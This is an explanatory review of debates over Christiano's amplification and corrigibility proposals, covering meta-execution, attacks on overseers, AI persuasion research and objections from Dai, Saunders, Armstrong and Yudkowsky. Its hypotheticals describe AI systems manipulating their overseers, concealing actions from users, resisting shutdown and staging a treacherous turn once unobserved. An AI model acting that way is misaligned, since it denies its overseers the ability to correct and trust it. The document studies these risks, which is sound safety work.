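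Parts tend to be simpler than wholes because, half the time, he would think of a larger question and then pick one of its parts. "When did [a] happen?" could come up as part of a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu, among many others. If every question has N parts, a part is certain to be simpler than the whole as long as the chance of guessing the whole from it is no more than 1/(2N). With 16 parts the limit is one in 32, so each part must leave out about five bits of information. Christiano was sure this was not the right definition and expected someone to improve on it.

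He also estimated how much testing for attacks was feasible. One person writing a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce two million. He expected people deliberately looking for trouble to find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random questions would, so testing the equivalent of 100 million random questions seemed practical.

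Christiano felt fairly safe in assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a thoughtful, well-briefed person. He felt unsafe about 10³⁰ and did not know where in between the danger began. In bits, this places k_A between about 27 and 100. For k₀, he imagined an overseer who answers only the billion most common questions, which already include questions of about 30 bits. The condition may well hold, but these guesses leave little room at the lower end of k_A's range. This sort of testing has the great advantage of not depending on how clever the attacker is, because even a superintelligence will not find an attack in a set of questions that contains none.

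### Meta-execution

Christiano's method for splitting questions was meta-execution. Its basic object is a message, which contains text and pointers to other messages or to agents. An agent sees only a few messages at a time. It can follow a pointer, create another agent, send that agent a message, or reply and stop.

Suppose that A fails badly whenever it sees the words "not playing solitaire", which was Christiano's example of a magic phrase. A user asks whether Anna is free to talk and adds, "Anna is not playing solitaire." Extending Christiano's sketch, the system could handle the sentence like this:

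1. The first agent sees only "What does [blue] tell us about whether Anna is free?" It asks another agent what [blue] is and learns that it is a sentence with the list of words [green].
2. Different agents look at the individual words. One sees "not", another "playing" and another "solitaire", and each can answer questions about its own word.
3. Using their answers, another agent writes "the assertion that [red] has the property [purple]". Following [purple] leads to "does not have the property [orange]", and following [orange] leads to "is currently performing the action [grey]".
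4. An agent that has to decide whether the assertion makes [red] busy asks about [purple]. It learns that [purple] only rules out one activity, and answers that the sentence gives no reason to think so.
5. The system writes its reply in the same way. Agents settle what the first character is, then the next, and can reduce each choice to questions with yes-or-no answers.

The system has used the sentence, but no agent has seen the three dangerous words together. Reading a thousand-word message this carefully would be extremely slow, so Christiano planned to spread the work over several rounds. One round would split messages into sentences, another would split sentences into words, and the smallest tasks would get the most care.

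An agent might still think of the harmful phrase on its own while composing a message. Christiano suggested that the agents could vary their behaviour at random, so that an attacker would have little chance of making them produce any particular unusual phrase. Voting could then deal with the rare accidents. If the harmful phrase were as common as "one more", he would consider the starting agent too insecure to save.

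Splitting sentences into words does not protect against an unreasonably convincing argument, because somebody eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano considered an argument unreasonably convincing if a person who fully understood how it had persuaded them would conclude that it should not have. To judge such an argument, the agents would have to decide whether [x] follows from [a] and [b] by explicit steps, without reading all three. Christiano hoped that this would expose many bad arguments.

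An attacker might get around this with an argument that still looks convincing when people review why it convinced them, and when they review that review, and so on. More rounds could never make attacking the system harder than finding such an argument. Christiano found it very hard to imagine one that was plainly wrong, and wasn't sure he should call it a weakness. Some real doctrines come fairly close, such as the belief that all doubts are the work of an enemy. A person who holds that belief will, on reflection, approve of having dismissed their doubts.

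### Whether small messages are enough

The method depends on agents with such narrow views still being able to reason about anything. Christiano called this the question of universality, and he later made a related idea more precise by defining ascription universality. But some human abilities cannot be broken into smaller tasks. A translator who learned French from examples may be able to translate a sentence without being able to explain how.

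Christiano proposed to split the tasks anyway and accept the loss. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and only be able to suggest that the user consult a dictionary. He cared mainly about whether many copies of this limited overseer could still become arbitrarily intelligent as a group, learning from outside experts what they no longer knew themselves.

If they could, the questions simpler than k₀ would form a small core of reasoning. Developers could record a human answer to each one in a giant table, and a system that consulted the table often enough could produce behaviour of any sophistication. If people are universal, some core must exist, because the set of all questions a person could put into words in a lifetime would be one. Christiano thought that finding a small core would require a better understanding of intelligence. He gave even odds that amplification, if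 it worked well, would use a core that people understood rather than a messy one learned from humans.

A commenter in the thread about Christiano's agenda doubted that such a system would reach the conclusions a person would, because hearing an argument changes a person's mind in ways that are hard or impossible to write down. If the system discards these changes every ten minutes, or even every day, its thinking may diverge considerably from a person's over a longer period. The commenter added that good short-term behaviour would therefore be poor evidence of long-term safety. Christiano, who evidently wrote the replies, wanted the system to be competent and to keep people in control while they reflected however they preferred. He did not require it to match a person's eventual views.

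A few very simple instructions are enough for an ordinary computer to carry out any computation, which gives some support to the idea of a small core. Eric Langlois used the same fact to argue against the method.

### Langlois's argument

Langlois's prize-winning comment argues that meta-execution can protect every agent and still leave the system as a whole open to attack. It rests on the idea of Turing completeness. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. The argument has four steps:

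1. The framework of meta-execution is Turing complete. One pointer can hold the contents of a Turing machine's tape, another can hold the position of its head, and agents can update both by following simple rules.
2. A particular system built in the framework need not be Turing complete, but experience with computers suggests that such systems become so very easily.
3. A meta-execution system that is useful for general questions is therefore probably Turing complete, even if nobody intended it.
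4. Some input can then make the system run a computation of the attacker's choice and return the result, although no single agent has been fooled.

The second step has good support. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of software that is unexpectedly Turing complete, describes the property as likely in almost any sufficiently complex system that nobody has carefully engineered to avoid it. Attackers often use the accidental computer inside a program against the rest of the program. One of Langlois's examples was *mov*, a processor instruction that only copies data from one place to another, but from which programmers can build any computation. Langlois thought that even people were approximately Turing complete, since some series of messages could probably get a person to work through an arbitrary computation as well as they could.

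His most useful comparison was with return-oriented programming, a way of attacking software without adding any code to it. A program contains many short pieces of code that end with an instruction to return to where the program was before. The attacker overwrites the list of return addresses, so that after each piece the processor jumps to another the attacker has chosen. One piece might load a number, the next add something to it, and a third store the result. The original programmers wrote every instruction, and each does what they intended, but the attacker controls the order.

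In meta-execution, the agents correspond to the pieces of code. Suppose the input is a long contract that defines each term by reference to other clauses. One agent looks up clause 12, another applies it to clause 40, and a third passes on the result. Each agent does its job correctly, but the person who drafted the contract chose the sequence of steps. A limit on computing time would not solve this, because a harmful computation may be short.

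The group can still go wrong even if k_A is greater than k₀ and no individual ever sees an attack. Christiano had acknowledged that his plan still lacked, among other things, a proof that well-behaved individuals make a well-behaved group. His example was a system that asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Each question is harmless on its own, but together they turn a helpful assistant into something that maximises a fixed and possibly mistaken description. He thought avoiding this would require the human to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous.

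Langlois's fourth step is less secure than the others, because running a computation is different from obeying it. A security researcher can work out on paper what a computer virus would do without infecting a computer. The attack succeeds only if the system treats the result of the computation as its own decision. That mistake is easy to make in meta-execution, where an agent that receives "the best plan is [blue]" can't tell from the message whether the plan came from honest reasoning about the input or from a procedure hidden in it. Developers could label everything that came from the user, but nearly every conclusion depends on the user's input somehow, so almost everything would soon be labeled. The argument gives strong reason to expect difficulty but doesn't prove that no design could work.

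William Saunders strengthened the objection. He considered a defender who accepts that the system will be Turing complete and hopes only that harmful inputs will be hard to find or will rarely work. In that case, giving each agent only a small view may make the system less safe, even though it makes each agent safer, because the system is less able to notice and avoid an attack. For example, a fraudulent email may combine an urgent deadline, a new bank account and a request not to telephone. An employee who reads the whole email may recognise the pattern, but three employees who each read one sentence probably will not.

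### What Christiano gave up

Christiano eventually conceded part of the point. In a note added to his original post about security amplification, he wrote that he still found the basic approach plausible, "but it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He did not explain what had made it clear, so it is unclear whether Langlois's argument was responsible. His wording leaves open that meta-execution could work in combination with something else, but he did not say what in the note.

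In the prize thread, he listed an earlier comment by another participant among the arguments that had persuaded him. The comment had cut off some lines of argument about security amplification and "forced me to lower my overall goals". He added that the point was simple enough that he should have seen it in advance, and that he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

This was probably the translation example, which Christiano credited to Wei Dai. The example is simple, and it shows that an overseer restricted to small pieces loses abilities that an ordinary person has. Christiano's response also fits, because he stopped requiring the amplified system to keep every human skill and required only that it still be able to reason and use experts.

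Developers who give up on security amplification can still use high-bandwidth oversight, in which H sees whole tasks. A participant in the prize thread worried about this version because it looks plausibly safe even if nobody learns how to prevent attacks on the overseer. A government at war, or a company about to lose its market, might dismiss such attacks as an obscure problem and deploy the system. A somewhat safer design could then make the world more dangerous by tempting people who would have refused to deploy an obviously unsafe one.

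Interest in the original proposal faded. A later reader searched LessWrong for security amplification and meta-execution and found only one passing mention in three years. The reader asked whether researchers had decided the problem was unimportant or had run out of ideas, and also shared Yudkowsky's doubt about bureaucracies of well-behaved agents.

### How easily AI persuades people

Christiano's estimate of k_A was a guess about what a careful person could withstand, and in 2016 no AI could hold a persuasive conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared modern systems with skilled human persuaders. In four experiments with 6,923 people, participants talked by text with either an AI or a person trying to change their minds. The main experiments concerned British policy questions, and participants rated their agreement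 from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than members of the public did. They also beat 56 elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the topics, had prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, they still trailed by 4.1 points. Among people who initially opposed the view they heard, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. In a separate test with real money, AI raised 14.7 pence more from each £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did.

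An experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues offers some support for restricting what the overseer sees. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the coached debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters, and its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37. But it was still as persuasive as some of the best human debaters available, so the limit reduced its influence without making it safe. Because the experiment changed length and speed together, it can't show how much short messages would help on their own.

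The findings about truth are more troubling for a human judge. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. The proportion of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied, and participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. An overseer who reacted the same way would approve bad advice without noticing anything wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the risks, since a misaligned AI could use persuasion on its auditors.

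H would be better placed than these participants, who had no training in spotting manipulation, no assistants to check the claims and no particular reason to look for errors. Knowledge of the subject gave some protection, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones. The study also measured shifts in opinion, a much milder effect than turning a careful person against the user, and it does not show where k_A lies.

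Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would help little in amplification, because A[n+1] learns from a judgement H gives soon after reading the argument. Even if H later changes their mind, the mistake will already be in the training data.

### Attacks on AI judges

After the first round, copies of the AI make most of the small judgements, so the plan also depends on how well they resist attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes every machine-learning system of the time as vulnerable to adversarial attack, and describes this as a serious problem for existing alignment proposals.

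Weaknesses of this kind come from training, and Christiano had said that security amplification could not repair them. They also undermine the assumption that simple questions are safe. A group of careful people may find no attack on H among 100 million questions, while A[n] fails on one that H would have handled safely. Developers therefore have to repeat the tests on every new AI.

Li and Hai found that copies of one model mostly make the same mistakes, so using more copies probably gives little protection. AI judges are easier to test than people because developers can try millions of questions on a copy without tiring it. But anyone who steals a copy can do the same in private and keep the questions that manipulate it.

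## Whether small tasks can teach an AI to keep its user in control

Small pieces may protect H from harmful messages, but H also has to use them to teach A[n+1], most importantly the disposition that Christiano called corrigibility. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing LessWrong contributor who won the largest prize in Christiano's contest, argued that H can't teach corrigibility through pieces small enough to be safe.

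### More than an off switch

The term came from a narrower problem. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can achieve nothing once someone switches it off. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, MIRI recalls proposing in 2014 that researchers look for ways to make AIs "corrigible", or "able to be corrected". Such an AI would reliably want to cooperate with its programmers, even as it became more powerful and before they got its goals right. Later discussions often dealt only with particular behaviours, such as respecting an off switch.

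In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano used the word "in the broadest possible sense". He wanted AI systems that would help him to:

- find out whether he had built the right AI, and correct his mistakes
- stay informed about the AI's behaviour and avoid unpleasant surprises
- make better decisions and clarify his preferences
- acquire resources and keep effective control of them
- ensure that his AI systems continued to do all this.

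An assistant that manages someone's savings could shut down whenever its owner pressed the off switch and still fail this standard, for example by never mentioning that it had moved the money to an account only it could use.

Christiano expected corrigibility to come naturally to what he called act-based agents, which follow their user's short-term preferences. Most users want their AI to stop when they tell it to, so an act-based agent stops. He contrasted this kind of agent with an AI that shares its user's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means of serving them. If that AI gets the values slightly wrong, it and the user become adversaries, and it has a reason to resist correction. Even an AI with the right values might disempower its user for a while to serve those values better. Christiano would call such an AI aligned but not corrigible.

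### The basin of attraction

Christiano's main claim was that a roughly corrigible AI will help make itself more corrigible. It may know its user's preferences only approximately, but it knows that the user would like the approximation to improve, so it helps find its own errors. When it helps build a successor, it tries to give the successor the user's preferences rather than its own distorted version of them. Christiano called this a broad basin of attraction, because many slightly different starting points lead to the same place. He compared the AI to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble does no harm, rather than along a balance beam.

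Errors can build up over many rounds unless each AI helps to correct those it inherits. Suppose an AI's picture of its user's wishes is off by 10 units, each round adds 2 units of error, and an AI that is off by 20 or more no longer accepts correction. Without repair, the error reaches 20 after five rounds. If each AI first helps to remove half of the error it inherited, the error falls to 7, then 5.5, and eventually settles at 4. But a single round that adds 20 units would still produce an AI that no longer accepts correction.

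Christiano relied on this to answer the worry that small errors would build up during amplification. He argued that the combined system would keep correcting gradual drift unless it was large enough to disrupt corrigibility. Developers could then treat failures as separate events and worry less about slight imperfections. He also thought the necessary knowledge was easy to acquire, since an AI does not need an accurate model of people to predict that they dislike being lied to, and it should usually be easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to devise one that does. A smarter AI should make these predictions better.

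He acknowledged that some small changes to a mind would undoubtedly take it out of the basin, so developers would have to design AIs whose likely successors stayed inside. An AI that learns corrigibility can also fail to apply it to unfamiliar inputs, so developers would still need worst-case techniques. He gave roughly even odds that there was a clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance. A later commenter compared the basin to a space probe that accepts new software by radio. Engineers can change almost anything about the probe from the ground, but if they accidentally send a program that does not work, the probe will not respond to any later signal.

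### What a translator knows

Dai's argument in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) starts from a translator who cannot explain how they translate. The translator's knowledge lies in connections deep in the brain that formed in response to whole sentences in context and may respond to nothing else. The French sentence "Tu me manques" means "I miss you", but word for word it is "you me lack". Workers who each see one word could easily produce "you miss me", which reverses the meaning. A grammar book would help with that sentence, but a good translator knows thousands of things like this that nobody has written down.

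Dai thought that a person's sense of how to help someone might work the same way. His argument runs as follows:

1. H's understanding of what helps a user and keeps the user in control is partly beyond introspection.
2. H can apply it only to a request that makes sense to a human, with some information about the user's situation. H uses it when deciding how to divide the request into smaller tasks.
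3. Amplification may have to split even this decision into pieces, either for security or because the request is too large for one person to grasp.
4. No human then sees anything that would call up the knowledge, so the AI cannot learn it from them.

To support the first step, Dai described what he does when he tries to be corrigible. He builds a picture of the user from the available information and what he knows about people in general, and uses it to work out what the request means. Then he looks for an action that balances the request, the user's values and, most importantly, the user's control. He could not have written down a procedure for any of this. An overseer who could not do these things would take requests too literally and often miss that a sentence had a second meaning.

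Christiano had answered the translation case by saying that the system could relearn lost skills from outside experts. Dai saw two problems with doing this for corrigibility. First, the small agents would contribute little beyond carrying out literal instructions, so it was unclear why they would be better than ordinary machine learning. Second, the outside experts would be human, so the AI might corrupt them by asking large questions and then learn from their corrupted answers. Asking only small questions would again miss what the experts knew. He concluded that an AI could not learn corrigibility safely, at least not in any way clear to him.

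### Trying to help and knowing how

In the discussion that followed, Dai imagined asking his AI to make some money. The AI hacks into his bank and leaves no trace, not knowing that this is against his morals. Christiano did not consider this incorrigible. He would have if the AI had hidden the hack because it knew Dai would object, or if it had weakened the usual ways for people to give feedback. He thought developers could plausibly prevent an AI from actively doing wrong in these ways. He considered hacking the bank out of ignorance a failure of competence, which a reasonably able AI would avoid and which was not bad enough to take the AI out of the basin of corrigibility.

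Christiano hoped to find a small core of reasoning that would never work against the user's control as amplification made it stronger, and that would gradually become better at understanding the user and detecting ambiguity. He was not optimistic about finding a core that was already good at those things. Dai then wrote that he had seriously misunderstood the word. He pointed to the items in Christiano's list about clarifying preferences and staying in control of resources, which seemed to require almost human skill in understanding people. Christiano said he had meant an AI that helps with these things to the best of its ability, however limited. He admitted that his post had been unclear and that he still had no simple definition. Dai added a note to the top of his own post saying that Christiano used the word differently.

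This clarification weakens Dai's conclusion but leaves much of his argument intact. An AI could perhaps learn from small pieces to want to help, even if it could not learn from them everything a person knows about helping. But Christiano's plan also required the AI to be competent enough to be in the basin, and he agreed that Dai's concerns were relevant to that step. He called the post a reasonable but not decisive objection.

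Another participant thought an AI would have to recognise which decisions mattered most, or it would not know when to consult its user. Christiano replied that simple considerations, such as whether an action is irreversible or uses a lot of resources, would usually be enough. An AI would not need great sophistication to notice that an agreement restricting all its future behaviour is a serious matter, though it might need it to tell which binding agreements are good.

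The wording of a small question can also leave out the user's control. In Christiano's example, an agent making toast for the user should not ask only for the fastest way to do it, because that way may have an effect the user would want to know about. It should ask at the same time for the method's advantages and drawbacks. His earlier example was a system that maximises a fixed description of the user's values. He preferred to ask what to do given a best guess about those values, since a sensible answer may be to find out more. Dai and Saunders had both misread that example, and Dai guessed that more than 80% of other readers had too. Christiano admitted that he did not know exactly what H should do to be corrigible, which is a problem because the plan requires H to demonstrate it thousands of times.

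### Saunders's dilemma

Saunders's prize entry distinguished two versions of the plan that people had tended to confuse. With high-bandwidth oversight, H sees a whole task at once, such as a full email conversation and the user's instructions. With low-bandwidth oversight, H sees only pieces small enough for people to check for safety. High-bandwidth oversight lets H use everything a person knows but exposes H to manipulative inputs. Low-bandwidth oversight protects H from those inputs but discards the knowledge that Dai described.

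In the thread under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Saunders explained the dilemma using two kinds of corrigibility. An AI has intent corrigibility if it never deliberately works towards a bad outcome, and consequence corrigibility if its actions leave the user in control. Suppose a user is willing to let an AI hack a bank as long as the user does not go to prison. The AI underestimates the police, who arrest the user. The user has lost control, although the AI never intended it. Saunders thought that no reasoner with limited abilities could guarantee good consequences in every case, so he asked for a guarantee only about intent.

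| Approach | Competent enough to keep the user in control | Never works towards a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth oversight | Could succeed | Could fail |
| Low-bandwidth oversight | Could fail | Could succeed |
| Ordinary machine learning | Could succeed through training | Fails once optimisation is strong enough |

He did not know whether any version between the first two would be good enough in both respects. He had some hope that preparation would help, because a low-bandwidth overseer faces a limited set of questions. Even if one person could not find an ambiguity in 15 minutes, a community of AI researchers might spend a long time working out how to find it and then train H and the assistants to do so.

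Dai replied that H would then be following a program one step at a time, like a "human transistor". If researchers could write such complete instructions, he saw no reason not to give them to a computer. Christiano answered that the written procedure might work but be far too slow, and that amplification could train a fast AI to approximate it. He added that a person can do much more with even a very short message than a handwritten program can. Dai said he would like to see experiments, and sent his post to Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought. Ought's tests with programming puzzles and film reviews measured whether people reached correct answers, so they did not settle this question.

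Language models have since changed one side of the dilemma. An AI no longer has to learn French, or what people usually mean by a request, from H's examples, because it learns both from enormous amounts of text before H begins training it. The overly literal AI that Dai described therefore looks less likely than it did in 2018. But the model acquires this knowledge in the large, unchecked pieces that low-bandwidth oversight was supposed to exclude, and nobody knows everything else it learned from the text.

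### Whether corrigibility requires knowing human values

Dai pointed out that Armstrong's first critique of amplification left out corrigibility. Armstrong addressed it in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), where he argued that a strong form of corrigibility requires an AI to work out what people truly value.

His example is a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photograph albums but won't have time to look through them all. The valet could influence the will by putting good pictures of one grandnephew on top, and it seems better to offer a representative selection. But suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, while the valet knows he also likes flattery and could gently get him to admit it. Or suppose he is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his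 prime, but is wrong about what he was like then. In either case, it is unclear which version of him the valet should keep in control. If he asks the valet to teach him what makes a good charity, the valet can turn him into any of several kinds of donor, all consistent with his vague present values.

From this Armstrong reasoned:

1. An AI can learn to avoid obvious manipulation, such as threats, lies and slanted information.
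2. This is not enough if the AI can convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour of conversation.
3. One therefore has to judge corrigibility by its results, which means comparing what the person ends up valuing with what they should value.
4. To make that comparison, the AI must do almost all the work of discovering the person's true values.
5. An AI that had done so could simply act on them, and corrigibility would add little.

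The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues make the second step less far-fetched than it was in 2018, although their AI was far from able to convince anyone of anything. Christiano rejected the third step. He did not want an AI to make him value something without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation, and he thought one could judge the AI by what it was trying to do. If he asked what it hoped to achieve and it answered "To get you to believe X", he would tell it to stop, and a corrigible AI would. If it lied, he could ask related questions and look for contradictions, which it could avoid only by building an elaborate web of lies. Christiano liked this test because it left no middle ground between an AI that behaves corrigibly and one that is working hard to deceive its user.

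Armstrong thought this was a better account of corrigibility than others he had seen, but he noted that true answers can mislead. A manipulative valet could say he was helping his employer write his will as well as possible, and it "wouldn't even be a lie".

Another commenter described an AI that is completely honest but has a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy. The AI tells its user that they should probably value X and offers to set out the main arguments on both sides. It explains them well enough to convince the user, and no amount of questioning reveals a hidden motive. If corrigibility means serving the user as they were before the conversation, nothing pulls the AI back to that user's views, so there is no basin of attraction. If it means serving the user as they are now, there may be a basin, but the AI can move it by changing the user's views.

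Christiano chose the present user. He wanted the AI to influence people's values only in ways they wanted, and expected it to be careful about irreversible commitments, but he was not trying to rule out moral error. He considered this kind of drift a separate and less urgent problem. Changes in work, schooling, family and religion over the last few centuries had also altered people's values without their approval, perhaps more than AI would. Under his answer, corrigibility can still be a property of an AI's motives, but a corrigible AI can lead its user to outcomes the user would once have refused. Armstrong still thought weaker forms of corrigibility would be useful as "training wheels" while people worked out how to describe their values.

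### Whether deference survives greater intelligence

In July 2018, Alex Zhu, who had discussed the plan at length with Christiano, published answers to common questions about it, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. In the comments, Yudkowsky said corrigibility was one of his two critical disagreements with Christiano. He agreed that corrigibility probably has a core that is simpler than human values as a whole, but doubted that an AI could learn this core from examples that people had labelled, because he considered deference "an unusually anti-natural shape for cognition".

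Yudkowsky compared deference to the belief that 51 is a prime number (it is 3 × 17). A superintelligence could conceivably hold that belief, act on it even to its own disadvantage, and be otherwise perfectly sane. But nearly everything else it knew about arithmetic would push it towards correcting the mistake, and developers would be very unlikely to produce such a mind by training on human guesses about what would follow if 51 were prime. Yudkowsky expected deference to meet the same resistance. A person of ordinary intelligence might learn to defer to aliens who eat babies. If that person became much smarter and started to redesign their own mind, their reasoning would lead them away from deference, however much respect they had learned to feel. On this view, an AI that was roughly deferential would tend to become less so, whereas Christiano expected it to become more so.

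A later commenter replied that learning about the world destroys a false belief, but not necessarily a wish to let other people run their own lives. This is a weakness in the comparison with 51. However, *a conflict between ai alignment and philosophical competence* (2025) gives another reason to expect some pressure against corrigibility. A corrigible AI that is wiser than its users would often have to accept correction from people who were wrong about very important matters, and it might find this hard to justify.

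Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check reasoning in small pieces. He argued that someone who can discuss Go aloud but cannot improve by playing it lacks part of general intelligence, so a complete system must include steps such as "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go". A person cannot see from the outside whether such a step is safe. If people knew which small steps add up to a corrigible and intelligent whole, he thought, they could use that knowledge to build the AI directly. His argument adds to Dai's worry that small steps would leave out what people know but cannot put into words, because he expected any capable system to need that kind of knowledge.

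Christiano agreed that any safe method of amplification could probably also produce a safe AI without it, though this would take enormous resources, and he called this a great reason to think amplification would be hard. He said his plan depended on whether people could combine agents without creating new optimisation against the user's control, and on how much larger a model had to be to behave corrigibly on every input. It did not depend on an AI learning corrigibility in one situation and carrying it into another. His best guess was that half of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about combining agents, and half was about whether any method like gradient descent, which trains a network through many small adjustments, could provide a worst-case guarantee.

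A participant in the same thread suspected that the broad basin was one of "seeming corrigible until you can perform a treacherous turn", meaning a sudden betrayal once it can succeed. An AI might spend 99% of its thinking on doing what a corrigible AI would do and 1% on checking whether it was still being tested. Christiano answered that such an AI would never have been in the basin. The basin only prevents an AI from gradually becoming less corrigible, so developers still have to detect this separate kind of failure. To make detection easier, he proposed giving an advantage to whatever searches for these failures. The searcher could share part of the AI's network and so use the same features the AI used to recognise a chance to betray its users. It could also have the simpler task of finding any input that gives the AI a suspicious thought, even if no harm would follow.

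### Formal goals and untested conditions

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) bears on how unnatural deference has to be, because it describes a way to convert nearly any goal into one that accepts shutdown and changes to the goal. For example, a robot that earns a reward for every box it delivers normally has a reason to block its off switch, because shutdown would prevent future deliveries. Under the converted goal, the training signal for each action is the reward the robot would expect if it could reject all changes without penalty. Blocking the switch then gains it nothing, since the calculation already assumes that no change will take effect. The robot also has to choose each action by this signal alone, without planning to influence later ones.

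The researchers proved that goals of this kind achieve the best performance possible for a corrigible goal and discourage an AI from deliberately modifying itself. In simple navigation puzzles, and in tests that gave language models the goal as a written instruction, the systems accepted shutdown and still performed well when nobody intervened. This counts against the idea that an AI must sacrifice performance to accept correction. But these results concern the narrow meaning of corrigibility. An AI with such a goal need not keep its user informed or help the user reach better decisions, which are the parts of Christiano's list that depend on the knowledge Dai feared losing. Training a powerful AI that really has such a goal is also a separate problem from writing the goal down.

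*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) questions whether people and a cooperative AI could find the remaining flaws in time. It compares them to a shipbuilder who must promise that a new kind of cargo ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but can test it only on a lake. Lake tests quickly reveal leaks and poor steering but then reveal nothing more, so success depends on understanding how the ocean differs from the lake. For an AI, the storm might come after it has run ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it does what it does. It might then discover a goal it had never considered because the goal had been out of reach, as a person might after coming into a fortune.

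An honest, helpful AI would report such a goal if it knew about it. But before the change, both the AI and its developers can only guess how it will think afterwards. Training against each visible fault may also hide the evidence without removing the cause. Max Harms, who had proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, now takes a similar view of the metaphor. He says that it masks a critical difficulty in his plan, and that his own formal definition would give an AI a reason to take over the Earth.

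The post concludes that this route to a powerful AI is almost certain to fail. That estimate comes from imagining flaws that would pass every available test, a method that the post notes could exaggerate the risk. The comparison with the ship is more persuasive, because it identifies an assumption in Christiano's basin argument. A corrigible AI helps to correct the flaws that it or its users can see, but the argument assumes that the other flaws will stay small until somebody notices them.

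## Tasks that need insight, and the cost of competing

People also solve hard problems using knowledge they cannot put into words. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* asked whether amplification could reproduce creative insight, in which a new solution suddenly appears after hours or years of thought. The commenter guessed that the brain builds and tests different framings of the problem, then uses them to search for solutions. People cannot observe how they build these framings or decide where to search, so it was unclear how H could split the work into questions for copies of A[n].

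Christiano agreed that this was the same difficulty as the translation example. The commenter then restated it as a problem of competition:

1. Reinforcement learning will presumably match people one day, even on problems that need insight, without copying or consulting anyone.
2. A reinforcement learner develops its own search habits by trial and error, so nobody has to know how they work.
3. In amplification, H has to divide the problem using methods that H can describe.
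4. H cannot describe the methods behind insight.
5. An AI built by amplification will therefore fall behind one built by reinforcement learning.

Christiano rejected the third premise. He argued that if a reinforcement learner can learn to behave creatively, amplification from a small core of reasoning can too. H does not need insight to propose possible solutions one by one and ask copies of A[n] to check each. The commenter objected that this would be exponentially slow. Christiano answered that AlphaZero has the same problem and handles it by searching a small part of the tree, learning from the result and searching deeper next time. He thought the hard part was searching this way without introducing harmful optimisation, which did not depend on H's ability to introspect.

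Wei Dai had a similar worry about learning from mistakes. If an ordinary neural network breaks a vase and receives negative feedback, training adjusts the network without anyone having to understand the decision. An amplified system that keeps its knowledge in a database has to work out that the database was missing the fact that vases break, even though each agent saw only part of the decision. Dai questioned whether it could do this in a reasonable time. The plan can compete only if learning all the small tasks is not much harder than learning the whole task directly.

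### Searching for a binary string

Saunders suggested in the prize thread that an AI could learn to search efficiently by starting with small problems. Suppose the task is to find a string of zeros and ones, *s*, that passes a fixed test F(*s*, *t*) = 1, where *t* is an input that changes from one question to the next. There are 2ᵈ strings of length *d*. Exhaustive search therefore takes up to 1,024 checks for strings of length 10, about a million for length 20 and about a billion for length 30. With these numbers, his scheme works as follows:

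1. H and copies of A[0] solve problems of length 10 by checking all 1,024 strings.
2. A[1] learns from the results to solve such problems much faster, for instance by recognising parts of the tree that contain no solution.
3. H and copies of A[1] search longer strings and skip the parts that A[1] has learned to rule out.
4. A[2] learns from those results, and the process continues.

In the best case, A[1] could find the last ten bits of any string in one step, given the other bits. Searching 20-bit strings would then take 1,024 calls to A[1], one for each possible first half, instead of 1,048,576 checks. If A[2] learned to find the last 20 bits in one step, searching 30-bit strings would take another 1,024 calls. Each extra ten bits would add about a thousand steps instead of multiplying the work by a thousand.

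The commenter doubted that what an AI learned at one length would help at the next. Suppose A[1] has learned that the first bit of *s* is almost always 0 if *t* contains an even number of ones, and 1 otherwise. The rule usually cuts a search of length 10 to 512 checks. A copy of A[1] then has to find a string of length 11. It asks one copy for a solution that starts with 0 and another for a solution that starts with 1. Each has ten bits left to find, but the rule concerns only the first bit, which the question has already fixed. Each search therefore takes 1,024 checks, and the total of 2,048 is no better than exhaustive search.

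An agent that could state the rule would usually need only one of those searches. The rule is somewhere in A[1]'s network, but A[1] cannot inspect it. The original objection about human insight therefore also applies to the trained AI.

The reply was to have the agent ask another question before it starts either search: "How likely is the search on this branch to find a solution?" A[1] can learn to answer this from experience without being able to explain its answer. Suppose there is one solution, each branch searched counts as 1,024 checks, and A[1] picks the correct branch 95% of the time. Searching the likelier branch first then takes an average of 1,024 + 0.05 × 1,024, or about 1,075 checks, compared with 1,536 when the first branch is picked at random. The worst case is still 2,048. AlphaGo Zero's value function similarly directs the search towards promising positions.

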